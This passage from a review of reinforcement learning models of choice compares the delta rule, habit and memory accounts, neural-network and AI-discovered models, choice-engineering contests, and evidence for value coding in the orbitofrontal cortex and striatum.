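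The estimated learning rates are less convincing than the accuracy data. Methylphenidate had no reliable effect on the RL learning rate overall (p = 0.29). It seemed to raise the rate in people who produced dopamine faster, but this effect was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.096). Sulpiride made people rely less on working memory, which suggests that dopamine affects working memory too.

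Westbrook and colleagues fitted models with memory and RL but none with a habit process. Their processed data are in a public repository, so someone could add one and refit the models. The three-key task should also let researchers count repeated mistakes. If methylphenidate made people repeat old mistakes more in large blocks, that would favour habit over RL, which predicts no such increase.

The results of a surprise test at the end of their experiment are harder to explain through habit. Participants saw two pictures from different blocks and had to choose the one that had earned more points. They did slightly better than chance, and better still when the difference in points was larger. Habit strengths depend on which key a person pressed, not on how many points a picture earned. Some of this success might come from a feeling of familiarity, since the pictures that earned more were usually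 those for which people had consistently pressed the same key. But people may well learn the value of a picture without using it to choose a key.

In *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning*, Bera, Fengler and colleagues (2026) used a similar test to defend RL. When they fitted choices and response times together, the estimated RL learning rate in 87 healthy participants was 0.0073, lower than when they fitted choices alone. The values learned at this rate predicted the participants' later choices between pictures, which the researchers had not used to fit the model. The model fitted to choices alone made overconfident predictions about these later choices.

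Setting the RL learning rate to zero made the model's responses too slow and its accuracy curves wrong, so some slow process seems necessary. However, a habit process could also speed up responses with practice, and the simulation did not test habit as a replacement for RL. The prediction of later choices is better evidence for RL because it concerns how much reward each picture had earned.

Whether the slow process is RL or habit also matters for interpreting clinical findings. Bera and colleagues estimated a lower RL learning rate, 0.0045, in 67 people with schizophrenia and suggested that impaired prediction-error signals might be responsible. If the slow process is habit, these patients may instead be slower to form habits.

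### Learning over days

Collins's habit process needs something else to steer it toward the right choice. In the worked example, it learned the right key because working memory guided choices to that key for several trials. Someone who chooses between two routes to work once a week has no such help, since working memory fades long before the next trip. If the person happened to start with the slower route, habit alone would make them more likely to take it again each week.

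The person needs a lasting record of outcomes to discover that the other route is usually faster. A running average, as described by RL, would provide one and would cope well with daily variation in traffic. Memories of particular journeys, which can last for years, might also provide one. People's ability to learn slowly from noisy rewards is therefore evidence against a model with only working memory and habit, but not necessarily evidence for the delta rule.

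Hitchcock and colleagues cite several experiments in which people later preferred options that had been rewarded more often, a preference that working memory and habit couldn't have produced. Collins accepts that tests after a delay generally fit standard accounts of RL, and limits the conclusion to the learning tasks in the analysis. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* combines RL with habit to model behavior outside the laboratory.

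An experiment could separate the explanations by controlling how often people take each action. A computer could show participants which key to press, so that they pressed two keys equally often for each of a hundred pictures. One key would earn a reward on 70% of presses and the other on 30%. A week later, participants would choose freely without feedback. If they chose by habit alone, they would have no preference, because they had practised both keys equally. If they preferred the more rewarding key even for pictures they didn't recognise, a stored value would be a much better explanation than memories of particular trials.

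## How well reinforcement learning models predict human choices

Comparing RL with a habit process shows which fits better, but both could fail to predict much of what people do. No model will predict every choice, because people are partly erratic. Researchers therefore need to know how predictable the choices are to tell whether a model that falls well short of perfect prediction could be much improved.

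### Measuring what a model misses

Researchers can estimate how much predictable behaviour an RL model misses by comparing it with a flexible neural network. A recurrent network takes in each choice and its reward, updates internal numbers that carry over between trials, and gives a probability for each option on the next trial. Training adjusts its connections until it assigns high probabilities to the choices people actually made. It has no built-in values or prediction errors, so it can learn almost any regularity. Researchers then test it on data that it wasn't trained on, where memorising the training data doesn't help. If it predicts these choices better than the RL model does, people's behaviour contains patterns that the RL model misses. If it does no better, the RL model has probably captured most of the predictable patterns in those data, although a larger network or more data might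 uncover others.

The usual score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the choices a person made. If a model gave 0.9 to one of those choices and 0.4 to the next, the score is 0.6, the square root of their product. Papers often call this accuracy, but it isn't the share of choices in which the person picked the option the model rated most likely.

The two measures can give different impressions. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of network with a standard model of how 1,392 people chose between two slot machines. The typical probability given to the choices people made rose from 58% under the standard model to 65% under the best network. But when the standard model was fitted to each person, its best guess was right about 80% of the time in short games and 74% in long ones, and networks that took account of who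 was playing were right only 2 percentage points more often on average.

People choose more erratically in long games, where trying things out is more useful. Luo and colleagues used neural networks to test whether these choices follow a hidden pattern. Long games remained 5 to 8 points harder to predict than short ones, even in people's first game and even when the networks could use earlier games. This doesn't rule out a hidden pattern, but it suggests that much of what a simple model treats as noise is in fact random, at least in that task.

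### Freeing one part of the model at a time

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, 2026) found a much larger gap in a different task and identified the part of the RL model responsible. (Summerfield also co-wrote the reward paradox paper.) The team studied 862 people who repeatedly chose among four options, each worth between 1 and 100 points. Each option's average reward drifted by about 3 points per trial, and individual rewards varied around that average by about 4. A block lasted 150 trials, and most people played five. Participants got the same hourly pay whatever they scored, but they still achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement over random choice.

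The researchers fitted every model to data from 690 participants, used another 86 to tune the models' settings, and tested the models on the remaining 86. They first compared 48 RL models. The best one used the delta rule, let the values of unchosen options fade back to a starting level, and included a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. They then replaced parts of this model with small neural networks, which gave it more freedom at each step.

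| Model | What can affect the chosen option's new value | Accuracy on unseen participants |
|---|---|---|
| Best RL model | Its old value and the latest reward, combined by the delta rule | 60.6% |
| Freed update rule | Its old value and the latest reward, combined in any way | 60.8% |
| Context | The latest reward and the old values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Memory | The latest reward and a rich memory of earlier rewards | 68.3% |
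| Unrestricted network | Any pattern in past choices and rewards | 68.3% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Over a block of 150 choices, a model that scores 68.3% assigns the whole sequence about 60 million times the probability that a model scoring 60.6% does, because the difference compounds with each choice.

The model in the second row could learn any update rule that uses only the old value and the latest reward, including rules that learn more from good surprises than from bad ones or that exaggerate large wins. It learned a rule close to the delta rule and predicted choices no better (p = 0.12), so the delta rule was already about as good as any rule limited to those two inputs.

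The model's main limitation is its architecture, meaning the information it stores and which parts of that information can affect an update. Suppose a player expects 50 points from an option and gets 70. Any rule that uses only those two numbers, whatever its equation, must produce the same new value whether the other options are worth 10 or 90 points, and whether the game has given many points or few so far.

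Letting the values of the other options affect the update closed more than half of the gap. This fits the evidence for range adaptation and other context effects, though the model doesn't depend on any particular one. Adding a richer memory closed the rest. The memory model and the unrestricted network did not differ significantly (p = 0.75), and more sophisticated networks gave similar results.

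### What the winning model keeps and drops

The memory model still has a value for each option, and people are more likely to choose an option with a higher value. The values of unchosen options still fade, and a separate component accounts for the tendency to repeat or switch choices regardless of reward. But the model calculates an option's new value directly from the latest reward, without using its old value or a prediction error.

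The value the model gives a reward depends on its memory of earlier rewards. The same reward produces a higher value late in a block than early, which encourages exploring at first and sticking with good options later. The main component of the memory controls how sharply the model distinguishes large rewards from small ones. This component also predicted how quickly participants responded, although the researchers had trained the model only on choices.

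Some incremental learning remains. Several components of the memory rise a little after large rewards and fall a little after small ones, much as a running average does. But they combine the rewards from all four options, so they track how rewarding the game has been overall, not how good any one option is. The finding is therefore evidence against gradually updating a separate value for each option, but not against gradual learning in general.

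In simulations, the RL models reversed some patterns in people's choices. Suppose two players each choose an option twice, and one gets 40 points and then 60 while the other gets 80 and then 60. With a starting estimate of 50 and a learning rate of 0.5, the delta rule values the option at 52.5 for the first player and 62.5 for the second, so the second should be more likely to choose it again. In fact, people were more likely to choose an option again after the first sequence, as though they expected the improvement to continue. The context and memory models reproduced this, but the best RL model and the freed one did not.

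People also made the same choice 6.9 times in a row on average, compared with 4.5 for the freed RL model and 7.5 for the memory model. Between these runs, they sometimes tried each of the four options once. The memory model came closest to matching how often people did this, but still did it less often than they did.

A weakness of the study is that it used one version of each model for all participants. The RL model had the same six parameter values for everyone, while a model with a rich memory could adjust to a participant's style during the block. Eckstein and colleagues ran further analyses and concluded that differences between participants don't explain their main results, but they accept that these may have contributed.

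*Recurrent neural network dynamics may not purely reflect cognitive strategies*, a commentary on a related study, points out that neural networks may predict well partly by detecting when a player has stopped paying attention. A bored player who keeps pressing the same key would produce long runs of one choice, and a model could learn to predict them without revealing anything about how people learn from rewards.

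### Learning models written by an AI system

Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, used the same human data but fitted the parameters separately to each person, as most psychologists do. They also replaced the network with short computer programs that people can read. A language model repeatedly edits these programs, and the ones that predict choices best become the starting point for further edits. A second stage simplifies the programs while keeping their fit at or above a set level.

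On the human data, programs selected only for fit scored 5.8 points higher than a conventional RL model and 0.9 points lower than a neural network. Their advantage over RL therefore doesn't depend on requiring all participants to share the same parameters. These programs were too long and repetitive to be very informative, so the researchers looked for ideas in the simplified programs.

In the simplified programs, the latest reward can replace the chosen option's old value entirely. If an option was worth 80 and now yields a reward of 30, its new value is 30. The values of the unchosen options drift toward an average of recent rewards. The programs initially appeared to update the chosen option's value gradually, but the researchers found that this was unnecessary when they used software to remove or replace operations one at a time.

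Overwriting by itself is the delta rule with a learning rate of 1, but combining it with the drift of the unchosen values leads to a surprising prediction. In one example, a player chooses option A three times. A's value starts at 50 and the other options' values start at 40. The average reward also starts at 50 and moves halfway toward each new reward, and each unchosen value then moves a fifth of the way toward that average. The table compares this model with a delta-rule learner that has a learning rate of 0.5 and leaves unchosen values alone.

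| | A pays 50, 50, 60 | A pays 90, 90, 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting: value of A | 60 | 60 |
| Overwriting: value of each other option | 46 | 56 |
| Overwriting: A's lead | 14 | 4 |
| Delta rule: A's lead | 15 | 30 |

Under the delta rule, the two earlier payments of 90 make the player more likely to stay with A. Under overwriting, they no longer affect A's value but have raised the player's expectations of everything else, so the player is more likely to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues found in the data that a high reward on the latest trial made people more likely to repeat their choice, while high rewards from the same option two to ten trials earlier made them more likely to switch.

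Some of the programs also implied that a single switch can erase the tendency to repeat a choice. Most models predict that the longer someone has stuck with an option, the more likely they are to return to it after trying another. But people became more likely to return as runs of the same choice grew to about five, and less likely after longer runs.

These predictions are impressive because nobody designed the programs to make them. However, the researchers tested them on the dataset that had produced the programs, so a new experiment would be more convincing. The agreement with Eckstein and colleagues isn't independent either, since both studies use data from the same people and share some authors. The overwriting rule would also produce the preference for rising rewards. Collins's habit model offers some independent support, because its fast memory can store a correct answer after one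 trial.

The programs for animals looked quite different. Fruit flies choosing between two odours seemed to learn from prediction errors, but with a learning rate that changed over time. The programs for rats choosing between two ports contained several learning systems that influenced one another. In a rat version of the two-step task, planning mattered, and removing model-free values usually had little or no effect on the fit.

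Monkeys chose among three images, and the experimenters occasionally replaced one with a new image. Earlier models gave a new image a high starting value to explain why monkeys tried it. This extra value had to fade at the same rate as other learned value, and the models underestimated the monkeys' initial attraction to new images. The new programs corrected this by tracking novelty separately from reward.

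Gradual learning from reward still describes some animals' behavior well in some tasks. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that tasks that look alike to an experimenter may involve different learning processes. The comparisons between people and flies differed in both species and task, so either could explain the difference in results.

### Using models to influence choices

A model of choice should also help someone influence choices. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition based on this idea. A participant makes 100 choices between two options and learns after each one whether the chosen option gave a reward. For each option, contestants pick exactly 25 trials on which a reward is available, and they try to make participants choose a target option as often as possible.

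A contestant with a model of learning can simulate how people would respond to different schedules and submit the most effective one. Dan and Loewenstein showed this with a simulated Q-learner, which learns by the delta rule. An intuitive schedule, which put the target's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end, led the Q-learner to choose the target 55% of the time. A schedule designed for a Q-learner raised this to 64%, but one designed for a different model, CATIE, achieved only 53%, so a schedule based on the wrong model can be less effective than an intuitive one.

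Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, conclude from results with people that designing schedules from quantitative models was the most successful approach. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), more than 3,000 people took part, and the winning schedule, which was based on CATIE, significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition.

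CATIE stands for Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration. Ori Plonsky, who co-wrote the competition paper, devised it with Ido Erev. It assumes that people average past rewards, but also that they can follow trends, repeat their choices and explore. CATIE would fit people who expect a rising payoff to keep rising, as in the four-option game, better than the delta rule would.

This kind of contest is a harsh test of a model, because the search for a schedule favours the sequences that would influence the model most, including some that would influence it only because it is wrong about people. Dan and Loewenstein add that the contest avoids the problem of deciding how heavily to penalise a complicated model. But a schedule's success also depends on how well its designer searched the possibilities, so Q-learning might have lost partly because its supporters searched less well. And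 since CATIE also learns from rewards, its win is evidence against Q-learning, not reward learning in general.

Contestants could also submit programs that adjusted the rewards in response to each person's choices. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the most effective of these, which made people choose the target 69.8% of the time. It outperformed every other entry, including all the schedules fixed in advance, so the conclusion that quantitative models work best seems to hold only for fixed schedules.

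Their program was based on the qualitative idea that people like regularity. At first it rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, and later every fourth and fifth. If the person tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target. Participants earned about as many rewards as they would have by choosing at random, and those who divided their choices more evenly tended to earn more.

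Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that models based only on learning from rewards may be incomplete. Their result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the program also hid the other option's rewards by placing them on trials when the target would also be rewarded, or by leaving them until the end. People who stayed with the target missed many of these rewards and had good reason to think the other option was worse. A delta-rule learner would also have given it a lower value. In the 2019 simulations, an adaptive program made a Q-learner choose the target 70% of the time without relying on regularity. To isolate the effect of regularity, an experimenter would have to give people equally frequent rewards in regular and irregular patterns.

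### Whether better prediction means a better theory

One could object that these results tell us little about the mind, because a network that predicts choices perfectly might explain nothing. Kasenberg and colleagues agree that basic science aims at understanding, and they describe their programs as candidate hypotheses that may not match what the brain does. They think the final test is whether a model can predict the results of new kinds of experiment, such as those that interfere with particular brain regions.

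Other researchers are trying to make automated searches for models rely less on how well a model fits the data alone. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds checks that a careful human modeller would make, including whether data can determine a model's parameters and whether those parameters correlate with independent measures of a person's cognitive traits.

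The standard RL model can be criticized without treating the unrestricted network as a theory. Eckstein and colleagues used the network to measure how much the RL model missed, then identified which of its restrictions were responsible. And a model that predicts earlier rewards will keep people with an option, when they actually drive people away, has the wrong explanation as well as an imperfect fit. The comparison is much less informative about what should replace the RL model, because the same data have been used to support two different processes: overwriting a value with the latest reward, and converting that reward through a rich memory.

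Nearly all this evidence also comes from bandit tasks. In her talk *Towards a general model of human reward-based learning*, Eckstein says that researchers often take both their tasks and their models from RL theory, and she calls the resulting lack of generalisation a limitation. If anything, using tasks from RL theory should favour RL models, which makes their failure in a bandit task more striking. But how well they predict choices also depends on the particular bandit task.

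In the four-option game, payoffs drifted and contained little noise, so an option's latest reward predicted its next one very well. Given the size of the drift and the noise, an ideal learner who kept choosing one option would put about half its weight on the latest reward, and over nine-tenths on the first reward after a long absence from that option. Overwriting the old estimate with the latest reward is therefore a fairly sensible shortcut. It would be a poor strategy if one option won 75% of the time and another 25%, because a single loss would erase everything a person had learned about the better option. People may well average over more trials in such a task, as the delta rule predicts.

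*Data driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* also supports RL. It used software that searches for equations and arrived at an RL model, though one that updates the estimated probability of reward nonlinearly. Choosing tasks that can separate the rival theories could help make progress. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a system that designs bandit experiments for which the current candidate models' predictions differ most. Its developers have tested it on simulated learners, and the obvious next step is to test it on people.

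The best defence of RL is that a model can be useful even though it is wrong. In the four-option game, the best RL model achieved 82% of the network's improvement over random guessing, although some of that improvement came from its tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* similarly argues that although no model yet explains every observation about dopamine and learning, temporal-difference models explain many and have helped researchers connect findings about cells and circuits with behaviour.

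Whether a reinforcement learning (RL) model is good enough depends on its purpose. A researcher who only needs to predict that people will come to prefer options with higher rewards can safely use the delta rule. A researcher measuring how fast patients learn has more reason to worry, because there are doubts about what a fitted learning rate measures. Simplicity is also a weaker argument for RL than it used to be. Across the human and animal datasets, the simplest programs that Kasenberg and colleagues found were on average 59% as complex as the models experts had written by hand, and nearly all the programs they tested predicted choices better than the experts' models did.

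## Whether the brain represents value

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman defended models in which people behave as if they compute and compare values. He compared them to a skilled billiards player, who makes shots that look like the answers to geometry problems but may know no geometry. This defense is usually enough for economists, but not for the neural reading of RL, which holds that circuits in the brain store values and that choices depend on them.

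Many brain cells fire more when more reward is on offer, but they may not encode value. A monkey that expects a large drink pays closer attention and moves faster, so a cell that tracks attention or speed will correlate with value too. A cell encodes value only if its activity follows value when attention, movement and the type of reward vary separately. Even then, the brain might use the signal for learning or emotion and make choices by other means. To show that the signal causes choices, an experimenter has to change the activity and see the animal choose as though the offer had changed.

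Most of the debate is about the common currency hypothesis, the idea that the brain compares different goods by converting them to one scale of value. "Value" here means the worth of a single good, such as a drop of juice. In RL, this is closer to the reward, r, than to the total future reward expected from an action.

### Grape juice and apple juice on one scale

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), a region of the frontal lobes just above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa describes the experiment in the BJKS Podcast episode *89. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa*. Monkeys chose between varying amounts of two juices, shown as coloured squares on either side of a screen. There was no correct answer, so the experimenters inferred the juices' relative value from the monkeys' choices. If a monkey was indifferent between one drop of grape juice and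 two drops of apple juice, grape was worth twice as much.

Some cells fired in proportion to the amount of one juice on offer, regardless of the other. Other cells fired according to which juice the monkey chose. A third group, which attracted the most interest, fired according to the value of the chosen juice, whichever juice it was. If the monkey valued grape twice as much as apple, such a cell should respond equally to two drops of grape and four of apple. When a monkey's preferences shifted from one day to the next, the responses of these cells shifted to match. Their responses did not depend on which side each juice was on or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose.

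The experimenters recorded from more than 900 cells, and about half belonged to one of these groups, far too many to be chance. This is good evidence that the cells encoded value within the task, because their responses stayed the same when juices differed in flavour and amount but had the same value.

Researchers have since found value signals in about twenty brain areas. Padoa-Schioppa therefore thinks that a value signal alone doesn't show that an area helps to make choices. The OFC remains interesting because it seems to contain both the values of the offers, which are the inputs to a comparison, and the comparison's result. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* (2024) found cells in monkeys' taste cortex that represented the subjective value of the chosen juice, but notes that nobody knows where the brain computes the values of the offers.

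### Changing an offer with an electrode

If silencing a brain region makes choices worse, that is only weak evidence that the region represents value. As Padoa-Schioppa points out, pulling someone's hair makes them worse at maths, even though hair plays no part in arithmetic. A better test is to try to shift choices in a direction predicted beforehand. Daniel Salzman and colleagues did this for vision in the early 1990s. When they stimulated small columns of cells that respond to motion in one direction, monkeys became more likely to report motion in that direction.

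The same method doesn't work directly in the OFC, because the cells for grape juice and the cells for apple juice are mixed together. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) got around this in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* by using the cells' adaptation to the range of values on offer. When the range is wide, the same increase in firing represents more juice.

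Suppose the two juices are equally good, drop for drop, and that cells fire between 5 and 20 times a second.

| | Drops on offer | Extra firing per drop | What 3 extra spikes a second are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape | 0 to 5 | 3 per second | 1 drop |
| Apple | 0 to 10 | 1.5 per second | 2 drops |

If a weak current makes all the cells fire three more times a second, it should have the same effect as offering one more drop of grape juice and two more drops of apple juice. The monkey should then choose apple more often. If the experimenter swaps the ranges, the same current in the same place should make the monkey choose grape more often.

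Ballesta and colleagues tested this in 97 sessions with two monkeys. On about half the trials, they applied a current of 50 microamps for the second that the offers were on screen. As predicted, choices shifted toward the juice with the wider range of values, and the shift tended to be larger when the ranges differed more. The correlation across sessions was only about 0.34, so the difference in ranges left most of the variation unexplained. On 33 occasions they ran two sessions back to back with the same juices and without moving the electrode, changing only the amounts on offer. The bias usually moved with the ranges, which rules out the electrode's position or the flavour of the juices as an explanation. The current also made the monkeys respond faster, as they normally do when the juice they choose is more valuable.

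Stronger currents, of 100 microamps or more, instead biased monkeys against the offer shown during stimulation. The two offers in these sessions appeared one after the other. Stimulation during the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two, also made choices more erratic. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that strong currents disrupt both the valuation and the comparison of offers. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation can also disrupt the comparison while leaving the offer values unchanged.

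The experiment with weak currents is the best evidence that cells cause choices by encoding value. It also agrees with the finding in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* that the decision circuit corrects for range adaptation. If the brain compared raw firing rates, adding the same amount of firing to both sides would not change the choice. The extra firing can favour the wide-range juice only if later stages give more weight to each spike from the cells that encode it.

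However, the evidence concerns only two drinks, so it does little to show whether the same scale covers sleep or friendship. It is also relevant to only part of RL, because the monkeys could see how much juice was on offer and didn't have to estimate it from past rewards, as a delta-rule learner must in a bandit task.

### Choices that survive without the region

If choices depend on values represented in the OFC, switching it off should disrupt them, but in rats it often doesn't. *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* (Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum, 2021) describes a version of the juice task in which rats chose between two kinds of food pellet by touching a screen. Using light to inactivate the lateral part of the OFC in well-trained rats changed neither their preferences nor the consistency of their choices. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic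 choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018) reports the same result for the medial part. Inactivation did disrupt the same rats' behaviour in another task known to depend on the medial part, so the method had worked.

The OFC did matter when rats had to revise a value. Letting rats fill up on one kind of pellet beforehand normally shifted their choices by an amount that depended on how much they liked that pellet. Inactivating the lateral OFC eliminated this relationship. Rats with an inactivated OFC also took longer to settle on a preference between pellets they had not encountered together before.

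Zhou and colleagues suggest that the core function of the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) is to represent the structure of a task, which the brain can use to work out values when necessary. In one experiment they describe, rats smelled two alternating sequences of odours, with rewards at the same positions in each. Cells in the OFC responded differently to the two sequences, even at positions where the odour and reward were identical. These cells must have been tracking where the rat was in the task, since value was the same in both sequences.

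Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) found that inactivating the lateral orbital cortex strongly disrupted choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) found that rats needed activity in both part of the OFC and a connected part of the striatum to make economic decisions. Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement, because an animal that has made the same choice thousands of times may no longer need to work it out.

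RL can accommodate these results fairly easily. A model-based learner could use the OFC to work out a new value, while established choices depend on something stored elsewhere. The results are a bigger problem for the idea that every choice passes through one region that values all goods on a common scale.

### The case against a common currency

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain does not normally use common-currency values to choose, in the OFC or anywhere else. They accept that the brain can compute such values when it has to. They define a value as a single number for a good's worth that is on the same scale for all goods and does not depend on the alternatives.

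They first argue that choosing often doesn't require assigning values to the options. Someone offered an orange or a car doesn't need to work out what either is worth. A very thirsty person takes the orange, and a person who has to get somewhere takes the car. If two options meet the same need about equally well, picking one at random does little harm.

Harder choices don't require a common scale either. A renter could compare flats one feature at a time and prefer whichever is better on more features.

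| Flat | Price | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| B | Middle | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Middle | Best |

Suppose someone choosing between two flats prefers the one that is better on more features. Flat A beats B on price and location, B beats C on price and size, and C beats A on size and location. No set of fixed values could produce these preferences, because A would have to be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. Hayden and Niv cite laboratory studies in which people prefer to look up one feature for all the options before looking up the next, which suits this kind of comparison better than adding up the worth of each option.

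They also describe how a swarm of bees picks a new home. Potential sites differ in about twenty ways, but each scout checks only three or four, and not very accurately. Scouts then advertise the sites they liked, and sites compete for followers until one wins. An observer who measured the scouts' signals would find that they correlated with the sites' value, although no bee had worked that value out. But the example still involves some valuation, because a scout that turns several features into one signal of quality has put them on a common, if crude, scale.

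Such examples show only that the brain could do without values. Hayden and Niv next argue that behaviour gives little sign of a stable internal scale. People's answers about what they value depend on how they are asked. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic concluded that people construct preferences when asked for them instead of looking them up. Experimenters can also change which snack someone prefers just by directing attention to one of the options. Attention might do this by changing the snack's value, but if the value changes with every glance, it adds nothing to an explanation based on the glances alone.

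Researchers measure value through choices, so a cell whose firing follows value perfectly also follows preference perfectly. To tell the two apart, they would need a case in which value and preference diverge, but their only measures of value come from preference. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem".

Their remaining arguments concern the recordings. In a 1999 study, OFC cells responded more strongly to the same reward when it appeared with a worse one than when it appeared with a better one. When monkeys see two offers in turn, activity at the second offer tends to reflect the difference between them. Both results look more like the outcome of a comparison than an input to it. If an experiment uses few rewards, cells that represent which reward is on offer, rather than how good it is, can also look like value cells. With three rewards, a cell's responses can rank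 them in six orders, and two of these match the order of value, one rising with value and one falling. If cells responded to identity at random, a third of them would therefore seem to track value. This last objection is weaker for the juice experiments, in which the amounts varied and the cells' responses changed linearly with them.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test based on addition. Cells that encode value should respond to two offers of 0.05 ml of juice, presented together for the first time, as they do to a single offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of nobody who had tried it. But a cell that encoded the total amount of juice would also pass, so a better test would combine different goods. Wolfram Schultz's laboratory has run a similar test, described on its page *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, in which animals chose between bundles that each contained two kinds of reward. Single cells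 responded similarly to bundles that the animals liked equally, even though the amounts of juice differed. The cells responded more strongly to a preferred bundle, even when it contained less of one component.

In the BJKS Podcast interview, Padoa-Schioppa agrees with Hayden and Niv that habits and many everyday decisions require no valuation, but he considers it a mistake to infer that valuation is never required or that the neural evidence is unconvincing. He also complains that they don't explain how a preference signal would differ from a value signal. The complaint is fair for an offer cell that responds to the amount of grape juice regardless of how much apple juice is offered with it, because a preference is always for one thing over another.

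The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both think the brain sometimes computes values and sometimes doesn't, but they disagree about which is normal. Experiments on difficult trade-offs can't settle this, because values are most useful for those choices.

### Slow drifts that look like values

The values most important to RL are those learned from experience, and the evidence that the brain represents them has its own statistical problem. Many studies have looked for these values in the striatum. A researcher typically fits a delta-rule model to an animal's choices, uses it to estimate the value of each action on each trial, and tests whether a cell's firing correlates with those estimates.

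In 2018 Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein showed that this procedure can find value cells where there are none. The usual test assumes that trials are independent, but a value learned by the delta rule changes slowly over many trials. A cell's firing rate also drifts slowly, for example because the animal tires or the electrode shifts. Two unrelated quantities that drift will often rise or fall together for long stretches, just as the price of bread and a child's height both rise over ten years.

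The effect can be very large. Suppose a session has 200 trials, and that the value and the firing rate each have a correlation of 0.9 from one trial to the next. The session then contains only as much evidence about their relationship as 21 independent trials. A test meant to wrongly flag 5% of cells unrelated to value would flag about half of them.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein raised a second problem. An animal's tendency to choose an action rises with the action's value, so a cell that encodes the tendency can be mistaken for one that encodes the value. When they applied a stricter analysis to basal ganglia cells that earlier work had identified as value cells, they detected no representation of value.

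One remedy is to compare each cell's activity with the values from other sessions, which it could not have been encoding. If the cell correlates just as well with those, its correlation with the values from its own session is weak evidence that it encodes value. Eun Ju Shin, Min Whan Jung and colleagues applied several tests of this general type in 2021 to recordings from the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus. They found that slow drift could not account for all of the value signals, though these were mixed with signals related to other aspects of the decision. The original analyses therefore overstated the evidence for value signals, but some of the activity probably is related to value.

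Drift is much less of a problem for the juice experiments. In the experiments by Ballesta and colleagues, the amounts on offer changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so a slowly drifting firing rate would not have matched them. The neural evidence is therefore stronger for the value of goods that an animal can see than for the learned values that the delta rule describes.

### Learning a policy without storing values

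An animal could learn from reward without storing the value of each action. It could instead store a tendency to take each action, strengthening the tendency when things go well and weakening it when they go badly. Daniel Bennett, Yael Niv and Angela Langdon proposed this in 2021 as a minimal, "value-free" model of how animals learn. RL researchers call such methods policy learning, because the learner adjusts its policy directly.

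Hayden and Niv illustrate the difference with four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that stores values should end up with estimates close to those numbers. A policy learner may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0, because always choosing the third action earns the most juice possible. Those tendencies don't show that the second action is better than the first or that the fourth is as good as the third.

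Hayden and Niv cite two behavioural results in favour of policy learning. In a 2011 experiment by Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw, participants saw the payoffs of both the option they chose and the one they didn't. They seemed to update the two options in opposite directions, as people would if they were learning which option to prefer. Signals in the striatum showed the same pattern. In another experiment, people learned about a pair of options that sometimes brought rewards and a pair that sometimes brought punishments. They later tended to prefer the better punishing option to the worse rewarding one. A policy learner would do this because it had learned to choose the better option in each pair and avoid the worse one. Hayden and Niv conclude that value learning cannot explain this preference. Learning absolute values cannot explain it, but a value learner with range adaptation would show the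 same preference, so the result doesn't favour policy learning over learning relative values.

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that policy learning still needs value in order to learn. They point to the formula for the policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust a policy to increase its expected return:

gradient of J = E[Q(s, a) × gradient of log π(a | s)]

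Here J is the agent's expected discounted return, π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and E is an average over the states and actions the agent encounters. The gradient of log π is the adjustment that makes the action more likely. Q(s, a), the value of the action, sets the size of that adjustment and reverses it if negative.

The agent needn't know Q exactly. In REINFORCE, the best-known method of this kind, it uses the return that actually followed the action as a rough estimate. Suppose someone is deciding whether to queue for a concert ticket or stay at home, where nothing happens. Queueing has a reward of −1, and the concert, one step later, has a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from queueing is −1 + 0.9 × 10, or 8. Let θ be the tendency to queue, so that

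P(queue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ))

After queueing, the learner changes θ by α × return × (1 − P(queue)). If θ starts at 0 and α is 0.1, θ rises to 0.4 and the probability of queueing next time rises from 50% to 60%. If the learner used only the immediate reward of −1, θ would fall to −0.05 and the probability to 49%, and the learner would eventually learn to stay at home and miss every concert.

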